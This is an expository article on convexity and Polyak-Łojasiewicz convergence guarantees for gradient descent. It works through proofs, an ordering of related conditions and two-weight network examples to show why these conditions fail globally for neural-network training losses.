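# Convexity and Polyak-Łojasiewicz guarantees for neural-network training: when they apply and what robustness they establish

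## What the convergence theorems say and what they assume

Almost all neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights step by step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The training loss measures how large the network's errors are on a set of examples. Convergence theorems show that if the loss has a certain shape, gradient descent brings it within a chosen distance of its lowest value after a certain number of steps. The textbook shape is convexity, roughly a single bowl. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality is a weaker condition than strong convexity, but it gives the same fast rate, even for some losses that are not convex. The PL inequality also limits how far noisy data can move the solution. Neural-network losses satisfy neither condition across all possible weights, so it matters exactly which assumptions and constants each conclusion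 depends on.

### The training loss and its derivatives

Write $\theta$ for the list of all $d$ weights and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the error on training example $i$ out of $n$. The training loss is the average

$$F(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Its lowest value is $F^*$, and a minimiser is any $\theta$ at which $F(\theta)=F^*$. There may be many.

For a language model, the usual error is next-token cross-entropy. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. $F$ is the average of this error over every position in the training text.

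Interpolation means that the model fits every training example exactly, so the training loss reaches zero. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, use a slightly more general definition, in which a single $\theta$ minimises every $\ell_i$. Squared-error regression with more weights than examples often allows interpolation. Next-token prediction does not allow it if the same preceding text has two different continuations in the data, because no model can give both probability one.

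The gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ is the vector of the $d$ partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent goes the other way:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla F(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. A point where the gradient vanishes is a stationary point, and gradient descent stays there if it arrives. The Hessian is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives. It has $d$ real eigenvalues, which give the curvature of the loss along $d$ perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. A negative eigenvalue means negative curvature, a direction in which the loss bends downward.

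Some assumption about the shape of the loss is unavoidable. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) opens with the standard negative result. Suppose the loss is defined on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, and that between any two points it changes by at most $K$ times the largest change in any coordinate. Any deterministic method that only evaluates the loss then needs, in the worst case, at least $\lfloor K/2\varepsilon\rfloor^d$ evaluations to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is $10^d$ evaluations. Variants of the result cover methods that use gradients or randomness. The loss near one point therefore has to be informative about the loss elsewhere, and the conditions below ensure this in different ways.

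### Smoothness and the descent lemma

A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes no faster than a fixed rate:

$$\|\nabla F(\theta)-\nabla F(\phi)\|\le L\,\|\theta-\phi\|\quad\text{for all }\theta,\phi.$$

$L$ is the smoothness constant. For a twice-differentiable loss, the definition puts every Hessian eigenvalue between $-L$ and $L$, so the sharpness never exceeds $L$. Integrating the gradient along the line from $\theta$ to $\phi$ turns the definition into an upper bound on the loss itself,

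$$F(\phi)\le F(\theta)+\langle\nabla F(\theta),\phi-\theta\rangle+\frac{L}{2}\|\phi-\theta\|^2,$$

that is, a parabola of curvature $L$ which touches the loss at $\theta$ and lies above it everywhere else. Now let $\phi$ be the next point of gradient descent with step $1/L$. The inner product equals $-\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|^2/L$ and the last term equals $\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|^2/(2L)$. Adding them gives the descent lemma:

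$$F(\theta_{k+1})\le F(\theta_k)-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|^2.$$

So each step lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient norm divided by $2L$. Nothing in the argument uses convexity.

On its own, the lemma yields a weak conclusion. The total drop over a run cannot exceed $F(\theta_0)-F^*$, so the gradient cannot stay large forever, and after $N$ steps at least one of the points visited satisfies

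$$\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2L\,(F(\theta_0)-F^*)}{N}}.$$

With $L=1$ and an initial gap of 1, 20,000 steps guarantee that the gradient norm is at most 0.01 at some iterate. The loss there may still be high, because the point may lie on a plateau, near a saddle or in a poor local minimum. This is the strongest classical guarantee that assumes neither convexity nor the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.

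### What convexity adds

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph:

$$F((1-t)\theta+t\phi)\le(1-t)F(\theta)+tF(\phi)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\phi\text{ and }t\in[0,1].$$

A differentiable function is convex exactly when it lies on or above all of its tangent planes. If the function is twice differentiable, this is equivalent to having no negative curvature anywhere. The tangent plane at a stationary point is horizontal, so a convex function never falls below its value there, and every stationary point is a global minimum.

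The tangent plane also gives a rate. Let $R$ be the distance from the starting point to a minimiser. Garrigos and Gower show that gradient descent with step $1/L$ never increases that distance, and the tangent inequality then gives $F(\theta_k)-F^*\le\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|\,R$. In other words, the gradient is at least as large as the gap divided by $R$. Put that into the descent lemma and write $\delta_k$ for the gap:

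$$\delta_{k+1}\le\delta_k-\frac{\delta_k^2}{2LR^2}.$$

The guaranteed progress is proportional to the square of the gap, so it shrinks as the gap closes. Solving the recursion gives $\delta_N\le 2LR^2/N$, and a more careful argument improves this to $LR^2/(2N)$. This rate is sublinear, so reducing the guaranteed gap tenfold takes ten times as many steps. The bound applies to the loss, not the weights. For example, the loss $x^{10}$ is so flat near its minimiser that it is already below 0.001 at $x=0.5$, half a unit away.

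Strong convexity removes flat valleys. It asks for a parabola of curvature $\mu>0$ underneath the loss, matching the one of curvature $L$ above it:

$$F(\phi)\ge F(\theta)+\langle\nabla F(\theta),\phi-\theta\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\phi-\theta\|^2\quad\text{for all }\theta,\phi.$$

Every Hessian eigenvalue is then at least $\mu$, the minimiser $\theta^*$ is unique, and with step $1/L$ the weights themselves converge to it:

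$$\|\theta_k-\theta^*\|^2\le\left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)^k\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2.$$

Each step removes a constant fraction of the remaining error. This is called linear convergence because the error falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

Strong convexity fails even for the simplest model with more weights than training examples. Suppose the model predicts $a+b$ and the only training example has target 1, so the loss is $F(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$. Every point on the line $a+b=1$ is a minimiser, and the curvature along that line is zero, so $F$ is not $\mu$-strongly convex for any $\mu>0$. Gradient descent with step size $\tfrac12$ still reaches a minimiser in one step, so some property other than strong convexity must make this problem easy.

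### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The PL inequality is a direct comparison between the size of the gradient and the height of the loss:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\,(F(\theta)-F^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta,$$

with some fixed $\mu>0$. The largest $\mu$ that works is the PL constant. Curvature does not appear in it, and neither does the position of a minimiser. Wherever the loss is still high, the slope must be steep. In the example with two weights both sides can be computed at once: the squared gradient norm is $2(a+b-1)^2$, which is $4F$, so the inequality holds with $\mu=2$.

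Fast convergence follows from the descent lemma in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}F(\theta_{k+1})-F^*&\le F(\theta_k)-F^*-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|^2\\&\le F(\theta_k)-F^*-\frac{\mu}{L}\,(F(\theta_k)-F^*)\\&=\left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)(F(\theta_k)-F^*).\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the descent lemma and the second is the PL inequality. The gap shrinks by the factor $1-\mu/L$ at every step, so about $(L/\mu)\log(\text{initial gap}/\varepsilon)$ steps bring it down to $\varepsilon$. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) points out that this proof is shorter than the usual one for strongly convex functions, although it covers more functions. Strong convexity implies PL with the same constant, because minimising both sides of the strong convexity inequality over $\phi$ turns the left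 into $F^*$ and the right into $F(\theta)-\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2/(2\mu)$.

For example, the function $F(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2+0.01y^2)$ is steep in $x$ and shallow in $y$. Its Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, so $L=1$ and $\mu=0.01$. The theorem guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the loss gap once $0.99^k\le0.01$, which takes 459 steps. The actual number of steps depends on the starting point. Gradient descent with step size 1 needs 230 steps from $(0,1)$, which lies on the shallow axis, but only one from $(1,1)$, where nearly all of the loss is in the steep direction. The guaranteed number is higher because the bound holds for every starting point and every function with the same two constants. If $\mu$ were $10^{-6}$ instead of 0.01, it would rise to about 4.6 million.

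Convexity plays no part in the proof, and there are PL functions that are not convex. The usual specimen is

$$F(x)=x^2+3\sin^2x.$$

The function $F(x)=x^2+3\sin^2x$ is not convex, since its second derivative, $2+6\cos2x$, equals $-4$ at $x=\pi/2$. Its slope is $2x+3\sin2x$, which can vanish only if $|2x|\le3$. Since $3<\pi$, the two terms have the same sign for every nonzero $x$ in that range, so $x=0$ is the only stationary point. Karimi and colleagues give $\mu=1/32$ for this function, and Garrigos and Gower prove the slightly looser $1/40$ case by case. Both values are valid but far from sharp, as evaluating $\tfrac12F'(x)^2/F(x)$ numerically gives a minimum of about 0.175, near $x=2.2$. With $L=8$, the guarantee for a hundredfold reduction in $F$ is 1,177 steps using $1/32$ and about 210 using the sharp constant, so even in one dimension a proved $\mu$ can make the guaranteed number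 of steps more than five times larger than the sharp constant would.

In 1963 Boris Polyak published the inequality in Russian as an example of an assumption under which gradient descent converges linearly. The same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in French. Every real-analytic function satisfies it near each of its stationary points, possibly with an exponent other than 2 on the gradient. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in their retrospective *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, add a third discovery from 1963, by Leżański, in German. In 2015 the three authors were looking for the assumption that gives the simplest proof of linear convergence for least squares. They first called what they found "strong invexity", but learned that the name was taken and named it after Polyak and Łojasiewicz instead. One conference rejected their paper on the inequality, but another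 accepted it in 2016. The name then spread quickly, and the paper now has several thousand citations.

### Which condition implies which

By 2016 the literature held a crowd of substitutes for strong convexity, most of them with longer proofs. Two of them matter for what follows. Write $\theta_p$ for the minimiser nearest to $\theta$. The error bound condition is

$$\|\nabla F(\theta)\|\ge\mu\,\|\theta-\theta_p\|,$$

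so a small gradient means that a minimiser is close. Quadratic growth is

$$F(\theta)-F^*\ge\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta_p\|^2,$$

so a low loss means that a minimiser is close.

For smooth functions, the error bound and PL are equivalent up to the value of the constant. Smoothness gives $F(\theta)-F^*\le\frac{L}{2}\|\theta-\theta_p\|^2$, and inserting the error bound yields PL with constant $\mu^2/L$. The converse goes through quadratic growth, which Chewi derives from PL by following gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Under PL, $\sqrt{F-F^*}$ falls by at least $\sqrt{\mu/2}$ per unit of distance travelled along the flow, so the path has length at most $\sqrt{2(F(\theta)-F^*)/\mu}$. Since the path ends at a minimiser, some minimiser lies within that distance of $\theta$, which rearranges to quadratic growth with the same $\mu$. Combining quadratic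 growth with PL gives the error bound.

The retrospective by Karimi and colleagues gives a refined ordering of ten such conditions. The table shows the main chain of implications. Each condition implies those below it, and the right-hand column gives a function that satisfies that condition but not the one above it.

| Condition | Inequality, with $\mu>0$ | Example that fails the condition above it |
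|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | $F(\phi)\ge F(\theta)+\langle\nabla F(\theta),\phi-\theta\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2$ | (top of the line) |
| Essential strong convexity | the same, only for pairs with the same nearest minimiser | half the squared distance to the interval $[-1,1]$ |
| Weak strong convexity | the same, only for $\phi=\theta_p$ | $\frac12x^2-\cos x+1$ |
| Restricted secant inequality | $\langle\nabla F(\theta),\theta-\theta_p\rangle\ge\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_p\rVert^2$ | $x^2(1.3+\sin\log\lvert x\rvert)$ |
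| Error bound, equivalent to PL | $\lVert\nabla F(\theta)\rVert\ge\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_p\rVert$ | $r^2(1+\frac12\sin(\alpha-10\log r))$ in polar coordinates $(r,\alpha)$ |
| Quadratic growth | $F(\theta)-F^*\ge\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_p\rVert^2$ | $\frac12x^2-4x+\frac32\log(x^2+1)+4\arctan x$ |

The remaining three of the ten conditions are quasar strong convexity, strong star quasi-convexity and strong quasi-convexity. For smooth functions, the first two are equivalent to the restricted secant inequality. Strong quasi-convexity follows from strong convexity and implies the restricted secant inequality, but it neither implies essential strong convexity nor follows from it. Of the ten conditions, only strong convexity forces a function of several variables to be convex.

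The polar example in the table, which Karimi and colleagues nickname the "toilet flush", is a spiral whose only minimiser is the origin. At some points the downhill direction leads away from the origin, so a gradient step can increase the distance to the solution while still reducing the loss by a constant fraction. PL bounds the loss directly, and bounds the distance only through the loss. The table's example for quadratic growth has the derivative $x(x-2)^2/(x^2+1)$, which vanishes at $x=2$ as well as at the minimum $x=0$. Gradient descent with step $1/L$ started anywhere to the right of 2 converges to 2, where the loss is about 0.84 instead of 0. Of the ten conditions, only quadratic growth does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum.

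When $F$ is convex, much of the ordering disappears because weak strong convexity, the restricted secant inequality, the error bound, PL and quadratic growth are all equivalent. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) proves that PL, the error bound and quadratic growth are also equivalent near a local minimum of a twice continuously differentiable function. A stationary point away from the minimum, such as $x=2$, does not affect this local result because a small enough neighborhood of the minimum excludes it.

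Karimi and colleagues worked out the refined ordering with help from Google's language model Gemini. This gives little reason to doubt the entries above, since each rests on a calculation of a few lines that a reader can repeat. They report one failure, in which they asked whether quadratic growth implies PL for smooth invex functions on a bounded closed region around the solutions, and the model produced wrong proofs both that it does and that it doesn't.

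Invexity is the property that PL shares with convexity. A differentiable $F$ is invex if some vector-valued function $v(\theta,\phi)$ makes

$$F(\phi)\ge F(\theta)+\langle\nabla F(\theta),v(\theta,\phi)\rangle$$

true for all $\theta$ and $\phi$. Convexity is the case $v=\phi-\theta$. The freedom to choose $v$ makes the inequality almost empty: wherever the gradient is non-zero, a long enough $v$ pointing downhill satisfies it. Only at stationary points does it have any content, and there it reduces to $F(\phi)\ge F(\theta)$ for every $\phi$. So a function is invex exactly when every stationary point is a global minimum, a result that Karimi and colleagues credit to Craven and Glover (1985). PL implies this at once, because a zero gradient forces a zero gap. Uniqueness does not follow. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) offers the bluntest example, a constant function, which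 satisfies PL trivially and has every point as a minimiser.

### The size of the constant

PL guarantees a linear rate for some $\mu>0$, but the theorem sets no lower bound on $\mu$. The constant can be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, the linear rate is worse than the sublinear rate for plain convex functions, a point Karimi and colleagues recall Francis Bach raising at a workshop in 2015. For least squares, $\mu$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

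The shallow valley $\tfrac12(x^2+10^{-6}y^2)$ supports Bach's point. The gap at the starting point $(1,1)$ is 0.5. After 10,000 steps, the PL bound is 0.495, while the convex bound $LR^2/(2N)$ is 0.0001. The PL bound is tighter only after about 16 million steps. One can use the convex bound instead if the loss is convex, but for a non-convex PL loss the only alternative is the statement about small gradients.

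For strongly convex functions, Nesterov's momentum method reduces the factor $L/\mu$ in the step count to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, so a factor of a million becomes about a thousand. No method that uses only gradients can achieve this for smooth PL functions in general. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) constructs examples on which every such method needs on the order of $(L/\mu)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gradient evaluations, which plain gradient descent matches up to a constant factor. This is a worst-case result that relies on specially constructed functions in many dimensions. Acceleration is possible under extra assumptions, for instance close to the solution of a twice continuously differentiable loss.

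The other constant in the ratio can mislead in the opposite direction. $L$ is the worst sharpness anywhere, including regions that training never visits or soon leaves. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier with two labels, Fox, Mishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Glocal Smoothness*, take the usual global value $L=\tfrac14\|X\|^2$, where $X$ is the matrix of input features. Once the model is more than 99% confident on every example, the local value is about $\tfrac1{100}\|X\|^2$ and steps 25 times longer still lower the loss. If $L_*$ is the smoothness constant where the gap is below $\delta$, they prove that gradient descent with the best possible step at each iteration needs

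$$\frac{L}{\mu}\log\frac{F(\theta_0)-F^*}{\delta}+\frac{L_*}{\mu}\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

iterations on a strongly convex function. The savings can be large, but $\mu$ stays in both denominators.

Training in practice uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples at each step, and here $\mu$ enters twice. If the estimate has variance at most $\sigma^2$ and the step size is a constant $\eta\le1/L$, the retrospective by Karimi and colleagues gives

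$$\mathbb{E}[F(\theta_k)-F^*]\le(1-\mu\eta)^k\,(F(\theta_0)-F^*)+\frac{\eta L\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

The last term is a floor that more steps do not lower. With $L=1$, $\mu=0.01$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, it is 0.05, and dividing $\mu$ by ten raises it to 0.5. Shrinking the step size over time removes the floor but slows convergence to a $1/k$ rate. Interpolation also removes the floor, because the gradient noise then vanishes at the solution, and it restores the linear rate. This theorem replaces one from 2016 whose assumptions could not all hold at once over the whole space, a flaw its three authors list among the criticisms of their paper.

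Two of the other criticisms on their list concern how much PL adds. One is that PL is hard to verify, because the sum of two PL functions need not be PL, whereas adding a convex function to a strongly convex one preserves strong convexity. The other is that some mathematicians regard PL functions as essentially strongly convex. Recent theorems partly support this view. A twice continuously differentiable function that satisfies PL everywhere and has a bounded set of minimisers is strongly convex near its solution, and an infinitely differentiable one becomes a linear least-squares problem after a smooth change of coordinates. PL allows some nonconvexity, but the survey *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) likewise describes global PL with extra regularity as a substantial restriction on a function's shape.

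The global PL condition can easily fail for cross-entropy, even when the loss is convex. Take logistic regression with one weight $w$ and one example, so that $F(w)=\log(1+e^{-w})$. This loss is smooth and convex, and it approaches its infimum $F^*=0$ as $w$ grows but never reaches it. PL requires the ratio $\tfrac12F'(w)^2/F(w)$ to stay above a fixed positive $\mu$. The ratio is 0.18 at $w=0$, 0.0033 at $w=5$ and 0.000023 at $w=10$, and it tends to zero, so no positive constant works on the whole line. A positive constant does exist on any bounded interval, as Garrigos and Gower note for logistic losses generally. Karimi and colleagues argued in 2016 that the linear rate therefore applies in practice as long as the weights stay bounded, which they thought reasonable when the set of solutions is finite. In this example no finite $w$ minimizes the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing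 the weight and the usable constant keeps falling.

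## Why the conditions fail over the whole loss of a neural network

The one-weight logistic loss is convex, and its PL constant falls to zero only as the weight goes to infinity. A network with more than one layer multiplies weights together, so convexity and the PL inequality both fail at finite weights. Both failures occur in a network with only two weights, whose loss is simple enough to work out by hand.

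### A network with two weights

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and no activation function. It multiplies its input by $a$ and the result by $b$. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared-error loss is

$$F(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2.$$

The minimisers are the points with $ab=1$, where the loss is zero. They form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

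$F$ is not convex, because the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are both minimisers but the loss at their midpoint, the origin, is $\tfrac12$. Convexity also fails between minimisers on the same branch. The midpoint of $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ is $(1.25,1.25)$, where the loss is about 0.16.

The PL inequality requires the PL ratio, half the squared gradient norm divided by the gap $F-F^*$, to stay above some fixed positive $\mu$. Here

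$$\nabla F=(ab-1)\,(b,\,a),\qquad\frac{\tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2}{F-F^*}=a^2+b^2.$$

The ratio is the squared distance from the origin, so any proposed $\mu$ fails at points closer to the origin than $\sqrt\mu$. The origin is a saddle, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and $-1$. The loss falls along the direction $(1,1)$ and rises along $(1,-1)$. Gradient descent started at the origin never moves, although the loss there is $\tfrac12$.

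There is no global smoothness constant either. At a minimiser the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0, along the hyperbola, and $a^2+b^2$, across it. The sharpness is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,0.1)$, and it has no upper limit further out. Near a minimiser with sharpness $s$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error across the valley by roughly $1-\eta s$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta<2/s$. A step size of 0.5 therefore works near $(1,1)$ and fails near $(10,0.1)$, even though the network computes the same function at both points. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero, have the same freedom: multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the sharpness but not the function.

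### Why almost every path converges anyway

Under gradient flow the two weights obey

$$\dot a=-(ab-1)\,b,\qquad\dot b=-(ab-1)\,a.$$

The time derivative of $a^2-b^2$ is $2a\dot a-2b\dot b$, and the two terms cancel. So $a^2-b^2$ keeps its initial value $c$ for the whole run. Since $a^2+b^2\ge|a^2-b^2|=|c|$, the PL ratio never drops below $|c|$ along the path, and

$$F(t)\le e^{-2|c|t}F(0).$$

The remaining starting points have $|a|=|b|$. If $a=b\neq0$, the flow moves in a straight line to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and the ratio again stays above a positive number. If $a=-b$, the flow converges to the saddle. These starting points form a line, and a random start from any continuous distribution lies on it with probability zero.

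PL therefore fails globally even though almost every run converges at a linear rate, because global PL requires a single rate that holds from every starting point. Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, recalls that PL holds with constant $\mu$ if and only if gradient flow from every starting point shrinks the loss gap at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$. The two-weight network has no such rate, because the time needed to get past the saddle grows without bound as the starting point approaches the bad line.

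Even when the PL condition holds along a path with its own constant $c$, the guaranteed rate can be far slower than the actual one. For the path from $(0.1,0)$, $c=0.01$, and the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction of the loss by time 230. Integrating the flow shows that the loss falls this far by about time 4.1. The PL ratio is 0.01 only at the start and grows with the weights to just above 2, but the bound uses the smallest value for the whole run.

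Gradient descent with finite steps behaves almost the same way, because each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$, which is close to 1 when the steps are small. The sharpness also stays bounded along any one path of the flow, because $a^2+b^2=\sqrt{c^2+4(ab)^2}$ and $ab$ moves steadily towards 1. Every path that does not run into the saddle therefore has its own $\mu$ and $L$, although no single $\mu$ or $L$ holds over the whole plane.

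One can also state the local result in terms of the loss. Wherever $F\le\tfrac18$, we have $ab\ge\tfrac12$, so $a^2+b^2\ge2ab\ge1$ and PL holds with $\mu=1$. No finite $L$ holds over this whole region, however, because it contains the entire hyperbola.

### Swapped and copied hidden units

For larger networks, symmetry does the work that explicit calculation did above. Consider one hidden layer with $m$ units, whose output is

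$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Swapping two units, together with all their weights, only reorders the sum. Each setting of the weights therefore has up to $m!$ rearrangements that compute the same function and have the same loss.

If $F$ were convex, the loss at the average of all the rearrangements could be no higher than the loss at each of them. In that average, every unit has the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weight, so a single unit with a larger outgoing weight could replace the whole layer. Convexity would therefore mean that $m$ hidden units never fit the data better than one.

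Global PL also leads to the same absurd conclusion, that some global minimiser consists of $m$ copies of one unit. If gradient flow starts with all $m$ units identical and $\sigma$ is smooth, the units receive identical gradients and remain identical. Under PL the flow converges to a global minimiser, so the units must be identical there too. Random initialisation prevents this in practice by making the units differ from the start, but the symmetric points are still part of the loss surface, and a global condition has to hold at them too.

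Duplicating a hidden unit can create stationary points that are not global minima. At any stationary point of a network with $m-1$ units, we can duplicate one unit and split its outgoing weight $v$ into $tv$ and $(1-t)v$ without changing the function the network computes. The derivatives with respect to the two outgoing weights equal the original one, and those with respect to the two copies' incoming weights are $t$ and $1-t$ times the originals, so all of them are still zero. As $t$ varies, each stationary point of the smaller network therefore gives a line of stationary points of the larger one. If the extra unit can lower the loss, none of these points is a global minimum. The same construction works for the feed-forward layers in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, because they contain hidden units of this kind.

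A loss with even one stationary point above its lowest value is not invex, so it cannot satisfy PL globally. Karimi and colleagues list as a criticism of their own paper that standard network losses are not invex, and therefore PL cannot hold for them globally.

### What PL forces near a minimiser

PL can still hold in a neighborhood of a minimiser, as it does around the hyperbola. But if the loss is twice continuously differentiable, even local PL strongly restricts the shape of the set of minimisers.

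The restriction comes from a short calculation, which Ben Nejma carries out with slightly different constants. Let $\theta$ be a minimiser with Hessian $H$, and move a small distance $t$ along a unit eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. To leading order the gap is $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$ and the gradient norm is $\lambda t$. The PL inequality then reads

$$\tfrac12\lambda^2t^2\ge\tfrac12\mu\lambda t^2,$$

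so either $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda\ge\mu$. No eigenvalue can lie strictly between 0 and $\mu$. Eigenvalues vary continuously as one moves along a connected set of minimisers, and none of them can jump across the gap, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues, the rank of the Hessian, stays constant.

*Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* proves that PL is equivalent to the Morse-Bott property near a minimiser of a twice continuously differentiable loss. This property means that the nearby minimisers form a smooth surface without corners, edges or crossings, and that the Hessian is zero along the surface and has eigenvalues of at least $\mu$ in every direction perpendicular to it. In the two-weight network, the surface is the hyperbola and the Hessian has rank 1 everywhere on it.

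For squared error under interpolation, the Hessian at a solution is $J^\top J/n$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's $n$ outputs with respect to its $d$ weights. The Hessian therefore has the same rank as $J$. If that rank equals a constant $r$ throughout a neighborhood of the solutions, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension $d-r$ and PL holds near each of them. A model with many more weights than examples can therefore have a high-dimensional set of minimisers and still satisfy local PL, provided that the rank does not drop anywhere on that set.

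### What PL would force over the whole space

If PL holds everywhere, the restriction is global. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, prove that every infinitely differentiable function of this kind on $\mathbb{R}^d$ has the form

$$F(\theta)=F^*+\|\varphi(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\varphi$ maps the weights to $k$ numbers and its Jacobian has rank $k$ at every point. Their proof follows gradient flow from each $\theta$ to the minimiser where it ends. The endpoint depends continuously on $\theta$, so the flow shrinks all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ onto the set of minimisers without tearing it. That set must therefore be connected and, like $\mathbb{R}^d$, contractible, which means that one can shrink it continuously to a point.

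The minimizers of $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ form the two branches of $ab=1$, which are not connected, so we can tell without computing a gradient that the loss is not globally PL. The loss is the square of $\varphi=(ab-1)/\sqrt2$, but the derivative of $\varphi$ vanishes at the origin, so the rank condition fails there. Since every squared-error loss is a sum of squares, only the rank condition can exclude one.

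Removing the bad stationary points would not be enough. Boumal and colleagues give the example

$$(x^2y-x-1)^2+(x^2-1)^2,$$

which is smooth and has no stationary points except its two global minimisers, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. It is invex but not PL, because two separate points are not a connected set. In two dimensions one might expect a pass between two valleys, with a saddle at the top. Here the valleys have no such pass at any finite point.

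A smooth globally PL function on $\mathbb{R}^d$ becomes convex when distances and straight lines are defined by a suitably chosen geometry. In many cases, a smooth change of coordinates turns it into a convex quadratic. In the exceptions, the set of minimisers has dimension three or more and is contractible but not diffeomorphic to Euclidean space.

Ben Nejma assumes that the set of minimisers is bounded and requires only that the loss have two continuous derivatives. The flow argument shows that the set is contractible, and the rank argument shows that it is a closed surface without boundary. A bounded surface without boundary of dimension one or more, such as a circle or a sphere, encloses a hole and so is not contractible. The set therefore has dimension zero and, because it is contractible, is a single point. All Hessian eigenvalues there are at least $\mu$, so the loss is strongly convex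 nearby. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal published the same theorem earlier in a blog post.

The paper's title overstates what its theorem shows for neural networks, though Ben Nejma is clear about the limits. The word "essentially" refers to the topology of the level sets, and the strong convexity is only local. The theorem also requires PL to hold everywhere or on a suitable contractible region. For example, the squared distance to a circle satisfies PL near the circle, where it is smooth, yet every point of the circle is a minimiser. The theorem also does not apply if the set of minimisers is unbounded. For any smooth $g$, the function $(y-g(x))^2$ is globally PL and has a whole curve of minimisers. Both limits rule out this network, because the hyperbola $ab=1$ is unbounded and PL holds only in a region around it.

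### Where minimisers cross

Local PL can fail too, and changing the target in the two-weight network from 1 to 0 is enough to make it fail. The loss becomes

$$F(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab)^2,$$

and its minimisers are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. A cross is not a smooth surface, so by the theorem PL must fail near the crossing. The calculation confirms it. The PL ratio is again $a^2+b^2$, and it tends to zero at the origin, which is now itself a minimiser. At the minimiser $(a,0)$ the non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is $a^2$. It shrinks to nothing as one slides along the axis to the crossing, where the rank drops from 1 to 0.

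A weaker inequality survives. Since $\|\nabla F\|^2=2(a^2+b^2)F$ and $a^2+b^2\ge2|ab|=2\sqrt{2F}$,

$$\|\nabla F\|^2\ge4\sqrt2\,F^{3/2}.$$

This is an instance of the general Łojasiewicz inequality, in which the squared gradient norm is at least a constant times $(F-F^*)^{2\rho}$ for some exponent $\rho$ below 1. PL is the case $\rho=\tfrac12$, and the crossing has $\rho=\tfrac34$. According to *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, such an inequality makes the loss grow at least like the distance to the minimisers raised to the power $1/(1-\rho)$. This power is four at the crossing, so a point with small loss can be much farther from the minimisers than quadratic growth would allow. Along the diagonal $a=b$, the loss is half the fourth power of the distance to the nearest axis.

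Gradient flow started on either diagonal, $a=b$ or $a=-b$, converges to the crossing at the origin, with the loss falling like $1/(8t^2)$ instead of exponentially. From any other starting point, $a^2-b^2$ keeps a constant nonzero value $c$, so the path ends on an axis at distance $\sqrt{|c|}$ from the origin and its PL ratio stays at least $|c|$.

The smooth-surface theorem requires continuous second derivatives. Boumal and colleagues mention $x^2y^2/(x^2+y^2)$, which has the same cross of minimisers but is globally PL with constant $\tfrac12$. Its gradient is continuous, but its second derivatives are not continuous at the origin. The losses of ReLU networks have kinks, where the theorem does not apply.

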